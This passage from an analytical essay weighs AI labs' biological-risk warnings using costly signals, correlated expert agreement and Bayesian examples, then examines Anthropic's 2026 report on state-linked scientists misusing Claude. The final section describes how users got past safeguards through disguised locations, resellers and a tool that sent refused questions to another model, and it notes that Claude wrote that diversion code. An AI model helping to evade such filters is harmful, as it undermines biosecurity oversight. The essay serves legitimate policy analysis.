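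By then OpenAI was limiting the release of its own new model, Astra. OpenAI may have copied its rival's marketing, or it may have found that a limited release made sense once it had a worrying model of its own. Altman's accusation is weak evidence either way because he was criticizing a direct competitor.

### Sincere and still wrong

A company that pays for safeguards shows that it expects to avoid a loss, but outsiders can't tell how likely it thinks the loss is. The believer in the example expected to avoid losses worth 6. It might have believed it had a 60% chance of losing 10 or a 1% chance of losing 600, and either would justify the same spending.

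In 2025, Anthropic called its decision to add protections to Opus 4 precautionary, and OpenAI said the same of its decision for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI also said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. These costly protections support only the claim that the companies thought the possibility was worth guarding against, which is weaker than the claim that they thought their models were dangerous.

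Even an action that proves a company believes its warning supports the warning only as far as the company's judgment is reliable. Suppose companies are three times as likely to believe such a warning when it is true as when it is false. The action then has a likelihood ratio of 3. Spending ten times as much on safeguards wouldn't raise the ratio, because the action already proves the company's sincerity.

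### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic used to promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. This promise constrained the company because breaking it would have damaged its reputation. Anthropic changed the policy in February 2026. Axios (2026) reports that the company will no longer pause development of a potentially dangerous model if a competitor has released a comparable or better one.

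Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. But the company could have changed its policy without changing its mind about the danger. If a rival is already selling an equally dangerous model, a company that pauses alone loses customers and prevents little harm.

Whatever the motive, outsiders learned something about how reliable such promises are. A promise binds a company only if the company would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. Suppose Anthropic would lose 12 units by pausing, and outsiders had assumed it would lose 20 in trust by abandoning the pledge. They would have expected it to pause. If it turned out to lose only 4 by abandoning the pledge, outsiders can't rely on a similar promise when keeping it would mean losing 12.

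Investors don't seem to have penalized Anthropic much. Fortune put the company's value at around $380 billion in April, and by October some investors thought it was worth about four times as much. Many other things affected that rise, and it wouldn't reveal a loss of trust among employees or regulators. Still, people who were relying on Anthropic's fear for its reputation should now give it less weight.

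Anthropic changed its policy publicly, which is better than breaking it in secret. Outsiders can reasonably treat the current version as a description of what the company intends now, but they have less reason to treat it as a prediction of what it will do in two years. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses this problem for governments that want to reassure rivals. A signal can accurately reveal a government's current aims and still fail to reassure them, because leaders get replaced and people change their minds. The paper adds that a penalty that looks large today may look trivial once the gains from breaking the promise have grown.

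Another dispute shows why the wording of a promise matters. After the release of Opus 4, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a forum post, criticized the company for changing an earlier commitment. A commenter asked whether Anthropic had technically kept its word, since it had only treated Opus 4 as if the model had reached the higher safety level. A promise is easier to enforce if it specifies what triggers it and lets an outsider decide whether that has happened.

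Anthropic has since made narrower promises. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads its share prospectus as saying that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. Outsiders can check whether the evaluators are there and ask them what they have seen. The promise would be stronger if a law or contract penalized Anthropic for removing them.

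### When one person pays

In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that the leading AI laboratories are "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* He reportedly left before his shares had vested and become his to keep.

A sacrifice like this is often better evidence of sincerity than a company's safeguards, because the researcher can't recover the money through extra sales. A resignation is also one person's choice, while a company's decision may be a compromise between people who disagree about the danger, or may follow a lawyer's advice. Semafor reports that one of his colleagues put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. Saying so in public might annoy an employer, but it is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up shares.

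People who resign can still benefit from it, by becoming famous, finding work with a campaign group or escaping a job they disliked. They also sacrifice less if they are already rich. Nor does resigning show that someone has relevant knowledge. The researcher was warning about AI in general, and someone who works on another part of a model may never have seen the results of its biological tests.

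A large company will occasionally lose a worried employee whether or not its models are dangerous. Suppose that in a typical year, 1 in 1,000 employees would resign with a public warning even if the models were harmless. A company with 3,000 employees would then have a 95% chance of at least one such resignation. Seeing one would therefore raise the odds that the models are dangerous by at most about 5%, however sincere the person was. Ten resignations from a twelve-person biology testing team would be much harder to explain if the models were harmless, though all ten people might have relied on the same faulty test.

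## When agreement among experts counts as confirmation

If ten experts resign or sign a letter because of the same faulty test, they have only one piece of evidence between them, however much each has sacrificed. *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) draws on psychological research suggesting that people are more likely to accept a message when a majority supports it. This habit is sensible as long as the members of the majority could have reached different conclusions.

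### What a follower's agreement adds

Goldman, who counts agreement among his five sources of evidence, argues that followers who merely repeat a leader add nothing to his word. He shows this by splitting the likelihood ratio for two experts who agree. One part is the first expert's own ratio, and the other is what the second expert adds:

*extra weight of the second expert = chance that she agrees with the first if the claim is true ÷ chance that she agrees with him if it is false*

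An expert who blindly follows another will agree whether the other is right or wrong, so his agreement multiplies the odds that the warning is correct by 1, which leaves them unchanged. The same is true of an expert who agrees only 80% of the time, as long as the rate is 80% whether the other is right or wrong.

A second expert's agreement adds weight if she might have caught the first expert's mistake. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second expert may have reached her view independently, for example by running her own experiment. Or she may have examined the first expert's reasons, looked for objections he had missed, and found that none held up. So a virologist who reads a company's whole file and tries and fails to refute it can add weight, even though all her evidence came from the company.

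Coady (2006), in *When Experts Disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle and offers a qualified defense of going by how many experts hold a view. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e Deferência a Especialistas*, explain his main example, in which people trust a particular weather forecaster. These people may be bad at predicting the weather but good at recognizing who can predict it. If so, their trust is evidence that the forecaster is reliable.

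An invented example shows how much it helps to know that others defer to an expert. An outsider thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real, and then a laboratory director warns about it. He thinks she is equally likely to be good at her job or useless. If she is good, she warns about 90% of real dangers and 10% of imaginary ones. If she is useless, she warns half the time either way. Her warning should raise his estimate to 21%. He then learns that several sensible people who know her record defer to her on this subject, which makes him 90% sure that she is good and should raise his estimate to 41%. However many people defer to her, his estimate should not go above 50%, because that is what it would be if he were certain she was good.

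The philosopher Jennifer Lackey also thinks opinions that depend on other people's can count. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains her argument with a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at three classmates' answers. Two of them agree, but one copied from the other. If the copier checked the answer first, or at least considered whether her friend was good at logic, the shared answer deserves a little more trust. If she copied blindly, Lackey says, she wasn't judging rationally, and that alone explains why her answer adds nothing.

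Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is rational. Millions of people tell a chicken's sex by how it struts, and one woman tells it by how it moves its head. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the millions say a chicken is male and the woman says it is female, an outsider should still put the chance that it is male at about 50%, because the millions have only applied one method many times. Barnett's test is whether you could have predicted the second opinion from the first. Outsiders can often use this test without technical knowledge. For example, if an organization has endorsed every warning a company has ever made, its next endorsement adds little evidence.

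### Where experts can share an error

Experts can make the same mistake because they share evidence, methods, incentives or background assumptions. Reviewers who read the same file repeat its mistakes, and laboratories that ask their models the same questions share a method even if the models are different. Two companies about to sell stock may both be tempted to exaggerate in the same way. Two research groups may both assume that lack of knowledge is the main thing stopping terrorists from making biological weapons. Shared assumptions are the hardest to notice because people rarely write down what they think everyone knows.

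In *The Value of Independence between Experts*, Wright (2024) distinguishes deciding for oneself from having a different perspective, and argues that a group needs both. Ten identical experts who decide separately are like one expert checking the same evidence ten times. A virologist, a counterterrorism officer and an engineer who has run a production plant would probably catch more errors in a warning about biological weapons than three virologists would.

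Experts can discuss a question and still be independent in this sense. Wright points out that if one expert gives another an argument, and the other examines it critically before accepting it, both can become more reliable. The danger is that people adopt a colleague's conclusion without examining the reasons. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) notes that people who can see one another's predictions make more similar ones, and that the group's performance can suffer. If experts write down an estimate before they talk and another afterwards, they can get most of the benefit of discussion and keep a record of what each of them thought alone.

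Outsiders shouldn't be suspicious of experts just because they have similar opinions. Experts may agree because they are right, as two accurate thermometers in the same room show the same temperature. Wright makes a related point against the philosopher Finnur Dellsén's proof that agreement is better evidence when the experts are more independent. The proof assumes that a dependent group and an independent group are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is true. If they are instead equally likely to agree on it when it is false, the result reverses. The strength of the evidence depends on whether the experts would also have agreed if the claim had been false.

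### How many experts a group is worth

In an earlier example, a report with a likelihood ratio of 3 raised an outsider's estimate from 10% to 25%. A second, independent report with the same ratio would raise it to 50%. If both reports rest on one source, the outsider should stay at 25%. (The numbers here and in the later worked examples are invented.)

Experts' sources often overlap only in part, a problem that *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) studies mathematically. Suppose two experts have each seen two test results, including one they both saw, and each result has a likelihood ratio of 3. Each expert reports a combined ratio of 9. An outsider who multiplies the two gets 81 and moves from 10% to 90%. But there are only three different results, so the correct ratio is 27 and the outsider should stop at 75%. The experts could prevent this mistake by saying which results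 they used, without publishing the results themselves.

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) gives a simple formula for how many independent estimates a set of correlated ones is worth. It applies to numerical estimates, such as how many more novices could complete a task with an AI system's help. Suppose there are *n* equally good estimates, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

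*equivalent number of independent estimates = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

The formula gives the number of independent estimates whose mean would have the same average squared error as the mean of *n* correlated estimates. If a single unbiased estimate has an average squared error of *v*, the mean of *n* independent estimates has an average squared error of *v* ÷ *n*. If the estimates' errors instead have a correlation of *r*, this rises to *v* × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *n*.

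| Number of estimates | Worth at *r* = 0.2 | Worth at *r* = 0.5 | Worth at *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

If the correlation between experts is 0.5, five experts count as about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above two. In general, the limit is 1 ÷ *r*, where *r* is the correlation. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) finds the same limit for experts who state probabilities. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* concludes that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile, although agreement varies widely between fields.

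How much another expert adds depends heavily on whether their errors are correlated with those of the experts already counted. If five experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, adding a sixth with the same correlation raises the equivalent number of independent experts by only 0.05, while adding an equally good expert whose errors are unrelated to theirs raises it by 1.

Nobody has measured *r* for people who assess AI and biological weapons, so outsiders can use the formula only to see how much depends on *r*. The formula also doesn't apply directly to yes-or-no verdicts. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers a group whose members all copy one answer with a fixed probability and otherwise decide separately. The majority's verdict keeps getting more sensitive to the evidence as the group grows, even though the formula would limit the group's worth.

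A unanimous warning from such a group can become less convincing as the group grows. Suppose the experts are equally likely to be repeating one source or judging independently, and that the source and each expert are right 90% of the time. A warning from one expert is 9 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. A unanimous warning from three experts is about 16 times as likely, but one from 20 experts is only about 10 times as likely. Twenty independent experts would seldom all agree, even about a real danger, so unanimity in a group that large suggests that they are repeating one source.

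### One informant who looked like many

An Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999 told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. American officials knew him by the code name Curveball. The Germans passed his claims to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out about 100 reports based on them.

In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that the United States had an eyewitness to Iraq's mobile biological weapons laboratories and three other human sources. Two years later, a presidential commission concluded that nearly all of the intelligence on the laboratories had come from the eyewitness, an informant code-named Curveball, and that he had made it up. One of the other three sources was a defector whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labeled a fabricator. American intelligence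 officers hadn't been able to question Curveball before the war. An analyst who searched the files would have found about 100 reports that agreed with one another, but because they all came from Curveball, their correlation was 1 and the formula counts them as a single report.

### Links among the people who assess AI

Nothing suggests that anyone in the debate over AI and biology is fabricating evidence, as the Iraqi informant Curveball did. But the organizations involved are closely connected, and an honest mistake could spread through some of those connections.

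The experts share tests, especially the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and other researchers published in 2025. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories. The expert average in Anthropic's Mythos 5 card comes from virologists who answered questions matched to their specialties. OpenAI has reported scores on virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, and the Forecasting Research Institute based a question in its expert survey on the test.

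High scores from several developers are good evidence that their models do well on these questions, but much weaker evidence that the models would be useful in a laboratory. If the questions misrepresent laboratory work, they mislead everyone in the same direction. This may already have happened, since AI had matched the best team of virologists on the test before the laboratory trial in which it gave novices no clear advantage.

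Developers also hire the same specialists. Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, took part in early studies by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. Deloitte bought the firm in 2024, and both Deloitte and SecureBio have helped Anthropic design biology tests. If a contractor's staff misjudge which parts of a plan are hard, that mistake can appear in several clients' reports.

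Some of the groups also share a funder. The foundation Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has funded SecureBio, the Forecasting Research Institute and some of RAND's work. RAND gets most of its income from the US government, so it depends on the foundation much less than a small non-profit would.

People move between the organizations too. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI before he led safety work at its American counterpart. These moves bring governments knowledge they need, but can also bring in a former employer's idea of which dangers are worth testing for. In late 2024, the two institutes tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI together and published joint reports, so their agreement about those models is closer to one opinion than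 two.

The companies discuss these risks with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) draws on experts from the member companies and from the wider safety and biosecurity fields. It separates the risk that AI might let less skilled people use existing biological tools from the risk that it might let experts create worse threats than before. Anthropic's two thresholds and OpenAI's two levels make much the same division. Because of those discussions, the similarity isn't independent confirmation that the division is right.

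Citations can also make support look broader than it is. The Forum's brief suggests that AI agents may help attackers with practical obstacles such as coordinating tasks, and cites a 2024 RAND study. According to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, that study found that teams with a language model did not write significantly better attack plans than teams with only the internet. The brief may be right about today's agents, which are far more capable than the models RAND tested, but the RAND study does not add support for its claim.

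### The December 2024 review and what came after

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, published in December 2024, was the best-known skeptical review of its time. Its 13 authors concluded that the available evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk. Much of their case rested on four studies of whether language models help people plan an attack.

| Study | Participants | Comparison with internet only | Result |
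|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | 9 to 12 students | No | Potential for uplift |
| RAND, 2024 | 45 | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Not published | Yes | "Minor uplift", significance unclear |

Gryphon Scientific was involved in all three studies that had a comparison group, as the review notes. If the errors in those studies had a correlation of 0.5, the three together would provide as much evidence as 1.5 independent studies. The review also says that all three found a non-significant increase, although its table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear.

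Three of the authors were from Cohere and one was from Mistral AI. Both companies release models for others to download, so they had a commercial reason to welcome the conclusion. Most of the other authors worked at universities or at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, and had no obvious commercial stake.

Anthropic's later planning trials and the study of novices at a computer both found a clear benefit from AI, contrary to the review's claim that language models did not meaningfully help someone plan an attack, compared with the internet. The review's other main argument was that information is only an early step, and that a would-be attacker also needs equipment, materials and practical skill. That argument has held up better, and the laboratory trial with 153 novices fits it, at least for models from mid-2025.

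The review also examined language models and specialized biological design tools separately, and found that both had serious limits. The Frontier Model Forum is now mainly concerned with AI agents operating those tools for people who couldn't use them alone. It cites a 2026 RAND assessment in which agents could already handle the first steps of choosing and running such tools. The review's conclusions about each technology alone therefore don't establish what the two can do together.

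Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the review, later co-wrote a 2025 paper on reducing the risk by filtering text about biological threats out of the training data for open models. This doesn't contradict the review, which called for better research on future models and didn't claim that the danger would stay low.

### Which agreement survives

Once the shared tests, contractors and assumptions are taken into account, some points of agreement still have good support and others have very little.

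| Claim | Who supports it | What they share | Independent support that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 models gave little help beyond the internet | RAND, OpenAI, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* | Gryphon Scientific | Moderate, and now mostly of historical interest |
| Leading models beat the average expert on virology questions | Anthropic, OpenAI, SecureBio | The Virology Capabilities Test or similar questions | Strong for such questions, weaker for virology in general |
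| AI helps novices with biology work on paper or at a computer | Anthropic's planning trials, the computer study with 57 novices | Models of about the same age | Good, because different teams used different tasks |
| AI had not greatly helped novices in a laboratory by mid-2025 | Anthropic's 2024 pilot, the trial with 153 novices | Few successes and limited time | Moderate, and mostly from the larger trial |
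| The newest models could help well-resourced attackers | Anthropic, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, some of the Forum's experts | Reliance on judgment, with little published testing | Weak |

The last claim may well be true. Anthropic has run the most relevant tests, and Lentzos has her own reasons to worry about people who already have scientists and laboratories. But no outside group has published a controlled trial of experts using a 2026 model, so an outsider who counts the names in that row will overestimate the evidence.

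The government institutes could provide independent confirmation most quickly, since they can test models without relying on a developer's questions. When the AI Security Institute found that models still struggled to complete a plasmid design, it added evidence that another high score on the virology test would not have provided. RAND could do the same by repeating its 2024 study with a new model and a different contractor.

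### When opponents agree

Agreement is more convincing when the people who agree would profit from opposite conclusions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a shared commercial interest makes two companies both warn about a danger, whether or not it is real. Otherwise, each decides separately and is right 90% of the time. An outsider who initially puts the chance of danger at 10% would raise that estimate to 16.1% after the first company's warning, and only to 16.6% after the second's.

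Suppose the second company were instead a developer of open models, which would profit if people thought there was no danger. Half the time, that interest would lead it to deny the danger regardless of the facts. In the other half, it would be right 90% of the time. A warning from this developer would raise the estimated probability that the danger is real to 63%.

In 2023, the SecureBio employee conceded that the early studies had not shown a danger. A year later, a group that included staff from Cohere and Mistral reached the same conclusion. SecureBio and the two companies have opposite interests, so a shared interest can't explain the agreement. It was therefore good evidence that the conclusion was correct.

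Experts with opposed interests can agree because they share evidence or assumptions. If two rivals both rely on a trial whose graders made the same mistake throughout, it can mislead them both despite their opposed interests. Outsiders should give the most weight to agreement between opponents who ran separate tests, though opponents in this field rarely do.

### Experts who change their minds

An expert who has warned about a danger for ten years will probably keep warning about it, whatever this year's evidence shows. Suppose she has a 98% chance of repeating her warning if the danger is real and a 90% chance if it is not. Her latest warning is then only about 1.1 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. If a skeptic has a 30% chance of starting to warn if the danger is real and a 3% chance if it is not, his warning is 10 times as likely if the danger is real, which makes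 it much stronger evidence than hers.

Bennington (2020) argues in *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion* that a change of mind can add weight to an expert's word if it seems to come from evidence and the expert shows no sign of bias. His example is Richard Muller, a physicist who had doubted climate science. In 2012, after his own research group had reanalyzed the temperature records, Muller announced that global warming was real and that humans were the main cause. Part of the group's funding came from a foundation run by Charles Koch, whose companies sell fossil fuels. Outsiders could see what had changed Muller's mind, and the foundation would not have wanted his conclusion.

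Bennington contrasts him with Avi Loeb, a Harvard astronomer who has argued that an object in the solar system may be an alien craft. Loeb has put up with a lot of criticism from colleagues, which could mean he has good evidence. But the claim has made him famous, and Bennington thinks a desire for attention might explain it. He adds that it isn't clear how much Loeb ever changed his mind.

When an expert changes her mind about a warning on AI, an outsider should ask what she read or did just before. The change is stronger evidence if it followed a new trial than if it followed a move to a new employer. If the outsider has already read that trial and updated on it, the expert's change of mind adds only her judgment of the trial. The outsider should also count the experts who changed their minds in each direction, since a journalist can always find a few people who have recently become more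 worried or less worried.

The 65 forecasters who reconsidered their estimates after the laboratory trial are a good example of experts changing their minds in public. Each had given an estimate beforehand, they all saw the same result, and the researchers reported changes in every direction. Outsiders can therefore see how much the evidence changed the group's estimates, without any forecaster having to announce a change of mind.

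An institution can seem to change its position when different people write its papers. RAND's 2024 study found no significant uplift, and in 2025 RAND published a paper arguing that existing models already increased the risk. The second paper had different authors and relied more on argument than on a new trial, so the two are better treated as separate opinions than as a change in RAND's view.

### Dissent that outsiders don't hear

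Experts can appear to agree much more than they do. Suppose that 100 people have read a secret file, and 60 of them think the warning based on it is right. If 30 of those 60 say so publicly, but only four of the 40 doubters speak up, the public concludes that 88% of the experts agree.

Experts who doubt a warning may have good reasons to keep quiet. Someone who thinks an attack would fail usually has a particular obstacle in mind, and naming it could tell an attacker what to work on. Fear of spreading hazardous information therefore silences skeptics as well as people who think the official warning is too mild. A skeptic who says only "I don't think this would work, but I can't explain why" may be more credible than she sounds.

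Employers can discourage dissent too. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that put their vested shares at risk if they criticized the company. Committees can exert a gentler pressure. Wright notes that government commissions in Norway and Sweden often publish consensus reports, and that members can feel pressure to give in to the others because they value presenting a united front.

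When no expert dissents, the evidence may be overwhelming, or some experts may be keeping their doubts to themselves. Outsiders can tell which only if someone asks everyone who has seen the evidence, including people who have left the organization, and keeps the answers anonymous. An outside body could collect a probability estimate from each person before they discuss the matter, then publish the spread of estimates and the number of people who refused to take part. If 20 people had access and 18 replied with estimates ranging from 2% to 70%, a legislator would learn far more from those results than from a joint statement with 18 signatures.

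## Anthropic's report of September 2026, weighed from start to finish

On September 10, 2026, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a 154-page report on people who had misused its models. Most of it covers hacking, fraud, surveillance and other harms, but the biology section describes five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work. As far as Anthropic knows, no private company had published evidence like this about its own product before.

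### What Anthropic reported

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus. Such research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that disguised the locations of its users, who included dozens of life scientists in regions where the company doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developer had also added a feature that sent a competitor's model the questions Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and told governments and the other AI companies affected. It also worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator was back within days.

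The table summarizes all five cases.

| Research | Who was behind it | What Anthropic's filters did |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application on chikungunya | Apparently civilian researchers, for work at a military institute | Blocked the requests |
| Bird flu's adaptation to mammals | A researcher in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional setting | Kept the work on its weakest models |
| Grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox and mpox | A state-associated laboratory, using a reseller | Allowed it, partly because the project aimed to weaken a virus |
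| Catalog of animal venoms, for new painkillers and other drugs | A state-supported program | Mostly allowed it |
| Redesign of toxins, mainly described as medical research | A national research program | Mostly allowed it |

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential, meaning the work could serve peaceful or harmful ends.

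The company withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and most details of the organisms and techniques. It explained that the people involved are working scientists, that it does not claim they intended harm, and that naming them could put them at risk. It presented the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers routinely get around its controls, not as evidence that Claude was contributing to an imminent threat.

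Some news outlets went further. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* said the scientists were using the models "to create potential biological weapons", and Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* left out the word "potential". Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, kept the company's caveat that it couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate. Both that article and CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* use the word "blocked", which is misleading for the last three cases because the filters let most of that work through and Anthropic banned the accounts later. Anthropic says it banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its rules on where people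 may use Claude.

### Five claims, graded separately

Readers can believe parts of this story without believing all of it. The table gives each claim an Admiralty grade, with a letter for how reliable the source is and a number for how credible the information is.

| Claim | Does Anthropic make it? | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The events happened | Yes | B2 |
| The users evaded controls | Yes | B2 |
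| The work was dual-use | Yes | C2 |
| Someone intended to make a weapon | No | F6 |
| Claude made a material difference | Only for some cases | F3 |

Anthropic gets a B rather than an A for statements about what is in its own logs, because it took 11 months to notice that its filters weren't running on its contractors' conversations.

It gets a C for interpreting biology. In the same month as the report, Anthropic announced that Claude had led the discovery of what might be a new gene-editing mechanism. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, an outside geneticist calls the results interesting but preliminary, and a researcher from Copenhagen says his unpublished work describes essentially the same finding. They disputed what the pattern meant and who had found it first, but accepted that it was in the data.

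The last claim gets an F because Anthropic has no track record, or none that outsiders could score, of judging how much its models help working scientists. Anthropic doesn't claim that anyone intended to make a weapon, so the F6 applies to commentators who make that claim.

### Whether the events happened

Anthropic almost certainly didn't invent these cases. Governments and at least one rival company have received some of its findings, and a company whose model answered the diverted questions could look for them in its own logs. If the story were false, competitors could easily embarrass Anthropic.

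Some of the report's admissions make Anthropic's safeguards look worse, so they count as statements against its interest. Claude wrote much of the code that diverted biology questions to more permissive models, because the developer presented the task as fixing a tendency to refuse too often. After the ban, Claude also helped edit write-ups of the chikungunya research.

The company lost little by publishing the report, because it had already decided not to serve the regions involved. But warnings can lead governments to restrict a company's products. Months before the report, an anonymous biologist writing in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* described how Anthropic took Fable 5 down after the US government ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals. The biologist thinks the company's own rhetoric was partly to blame.

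Outsiders can't contact the laboratories because Anthropic withheld their names. Protecting scientists who may be innocent is a good reason to do that, but it doesn't explain everything the report leaves out. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the company didn't say how many of the 35 research efforts had notable dual-use potential. Readers would learn a lot from knowing whether it was three or 15, and neither number would identify anyone.

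Dozens of news stories about the cases don't confirm Anthropic's account, because they all rely on it. Simon Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2* mentions a BBC report in which Google said someone had asked its Gemini model how to make biological weapons. That suggests other companies see worrying requests too, but it doesn't show that Anthropic described its cases correctly. A government or the rival company could show that by confirming a single case, without naming the laboratory.

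### What the evasion means

Even people who disagree about the rest of the report accept that the users got around Anthropic's controls. A company can directly observe the evidence for this, such as disguised connections, resellers and randomly generated email addresses. Anthropic has an interest in the finding because it supports the company's view that providers should verify their users' identities, but that hardly matters if the logs are as clear as the company suggests.

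Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has campaigned for years against gain-of-function research, reads the evasion as a sign of guilt. In an earlier essay, he asked why anyone would hide from Claude and concluded that the chikungunya group had "a hidden agenda". He argued that because virologists sign their papers and grant proposals, AI companies should ban anyone who won't identify themselves.

However, Anthropic doesn't serve the users' regions, so even someone there who wanted help with a cancer study would have had to disguise their location. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, told Gounder that evasion could reflect a desire for secrecy, which can be a sign of a weapons program, but could also reflect scientists wanting the best available tools for their careers. An anonymous expert she interviewed thought the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers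 trying to get the same help as their American and European colleagues.

Some of the users did more than disguise their location. The chikungunya platform's developer built a way around the biology filters, and the researcher working on toxins told Claude to keep descriptions in progress reports vague. A regional block doesn't explain either action. But a virologist who keeps getting refusals may want a way around them whatever she is working on, and scientists sometimes write vaguely to protect unpublished results.

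### Dual-use research and ordinary research

Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told *Science* that many, if not all, of the experiments were essentially basic biology, according to the Greek report *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;* by Dnews. Researchers often study mutations that already exist in nature to learn how a virus causes disease or spreads. Dnews adds that some scientists found Anthropic's presentation too dramatic.

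Basic research can also be dual-use, so Andersen may not be contradicting the company. Koblentz calls biological research "multi-use" because the same work can serve science, commerce, defense or attack. He also notes that all the pathogens in the cases already cause disease in parts of the world, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. The US military funds research on infectious diseases to protect its troops.

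The work was probably dual-use, but so is a lot of research that nobody worries about. Wain-Hobson disagrees about the chikungunya project. He argues that such work can't produce anything useful and that the only reason to do it today is to threaten or do harm. But Anthropic accepts that similar research could lead to better vaccines and treatments.

Both critics have something at stake. Andersen works in a field that stricter rules would restrict, and Wain-Hobson has spent years arguing for such rules. Anthropic has a commercial interest in its conclusion that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology capabilities is through programs for trusted users. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) had reported that Claude designed proteins that bound to 14 of 15 targets, an early step in developing drugs. A trusted-user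 program would let Anthropic sell that ability to drug companies while refusing strangers. The recommendation may still be right, but outsiders should judge it on its merits rather than take Anthropic's word for it.

### Whether anyone intended a weapon

Anthropic argues that innocent-looking requests don't rule out a weapons program, because sophisticated users know how to hide their aims. The scientists themselves may not know they are working on a weapon. The Soviet program Biopreparat, for example, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

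This is a fair reason not to feel reassured, but it can't make an innocent-looking request evidence of a weapon. If 90% of weapons researchers and 99% of ordinary researchers make requests that look innocent, such a request slightly lowers the probability that the researcher is working on a weapon.

An outsider might combine the clues for a project like the chikungunya one as follows, using invented numbers. Suppose 2% of such projects serve a weapons program. Everyone who uses Claude from a blocked region has to disguise their location, so the disguise has a likelihood ratio of 1. Suppose 60% of weapons projects and 20% of ordinary ones take place at a military institute, a ratio of 3. Suppose also that 80% of weapons researchers and 40% of ordinary ones try to get around the biology filters, a ratio of 2. Together, the clues multiply the odds by 6, which raises the probability from 2% to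 11%.

The table shows that the result depends mostly on two inputs. The right-hand column gives the result for someone who, like Wain-Hobson, treats hiding from Claude as suspicious in itself and gives it a ratio of 5.

| Prior | Hiding location has a ratio of 1 | Hiding location has a ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | about 1% | 6% |
| 2% | 11% | 38% |
| 10% | 40% | 77% |

People who agree on every fact in the report can therefore reach estimates anywhere from 1% to 77%. The calculation also assumes that the clues are independent. If researchers at military institutes are more likely to try to get around filters whatever they are working on, multiplying the two ratios counts some of the evidence twice. In the extreme case where the filter clue adds nothing, the 11% estimate falls to 6%.

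Secrecy hinders outsiders more here than anywhere else in the report. Koblentz told Gounder that nobody could determine from the report what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons program. He would want to see the researcher's publications, the institution and its funding, and other evidence that the country has an active program. These details would help an outsider choose between a prior of 0.2% and one of 10%, but Anthropic withheld nearly all of them. The governments that received its findings are much better placed to make this calculation.

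Anthropic also chose which cases to publish, and it describes them as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse. Suppose a company examined 35 ordinary projects. On the invented figures above, each would have an 8% chance of being at a military institute and trying to get around the filters, so the company would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one such project to write about. One suspicious case is therefore very weak evidence that any of the 35 is a weapons program.

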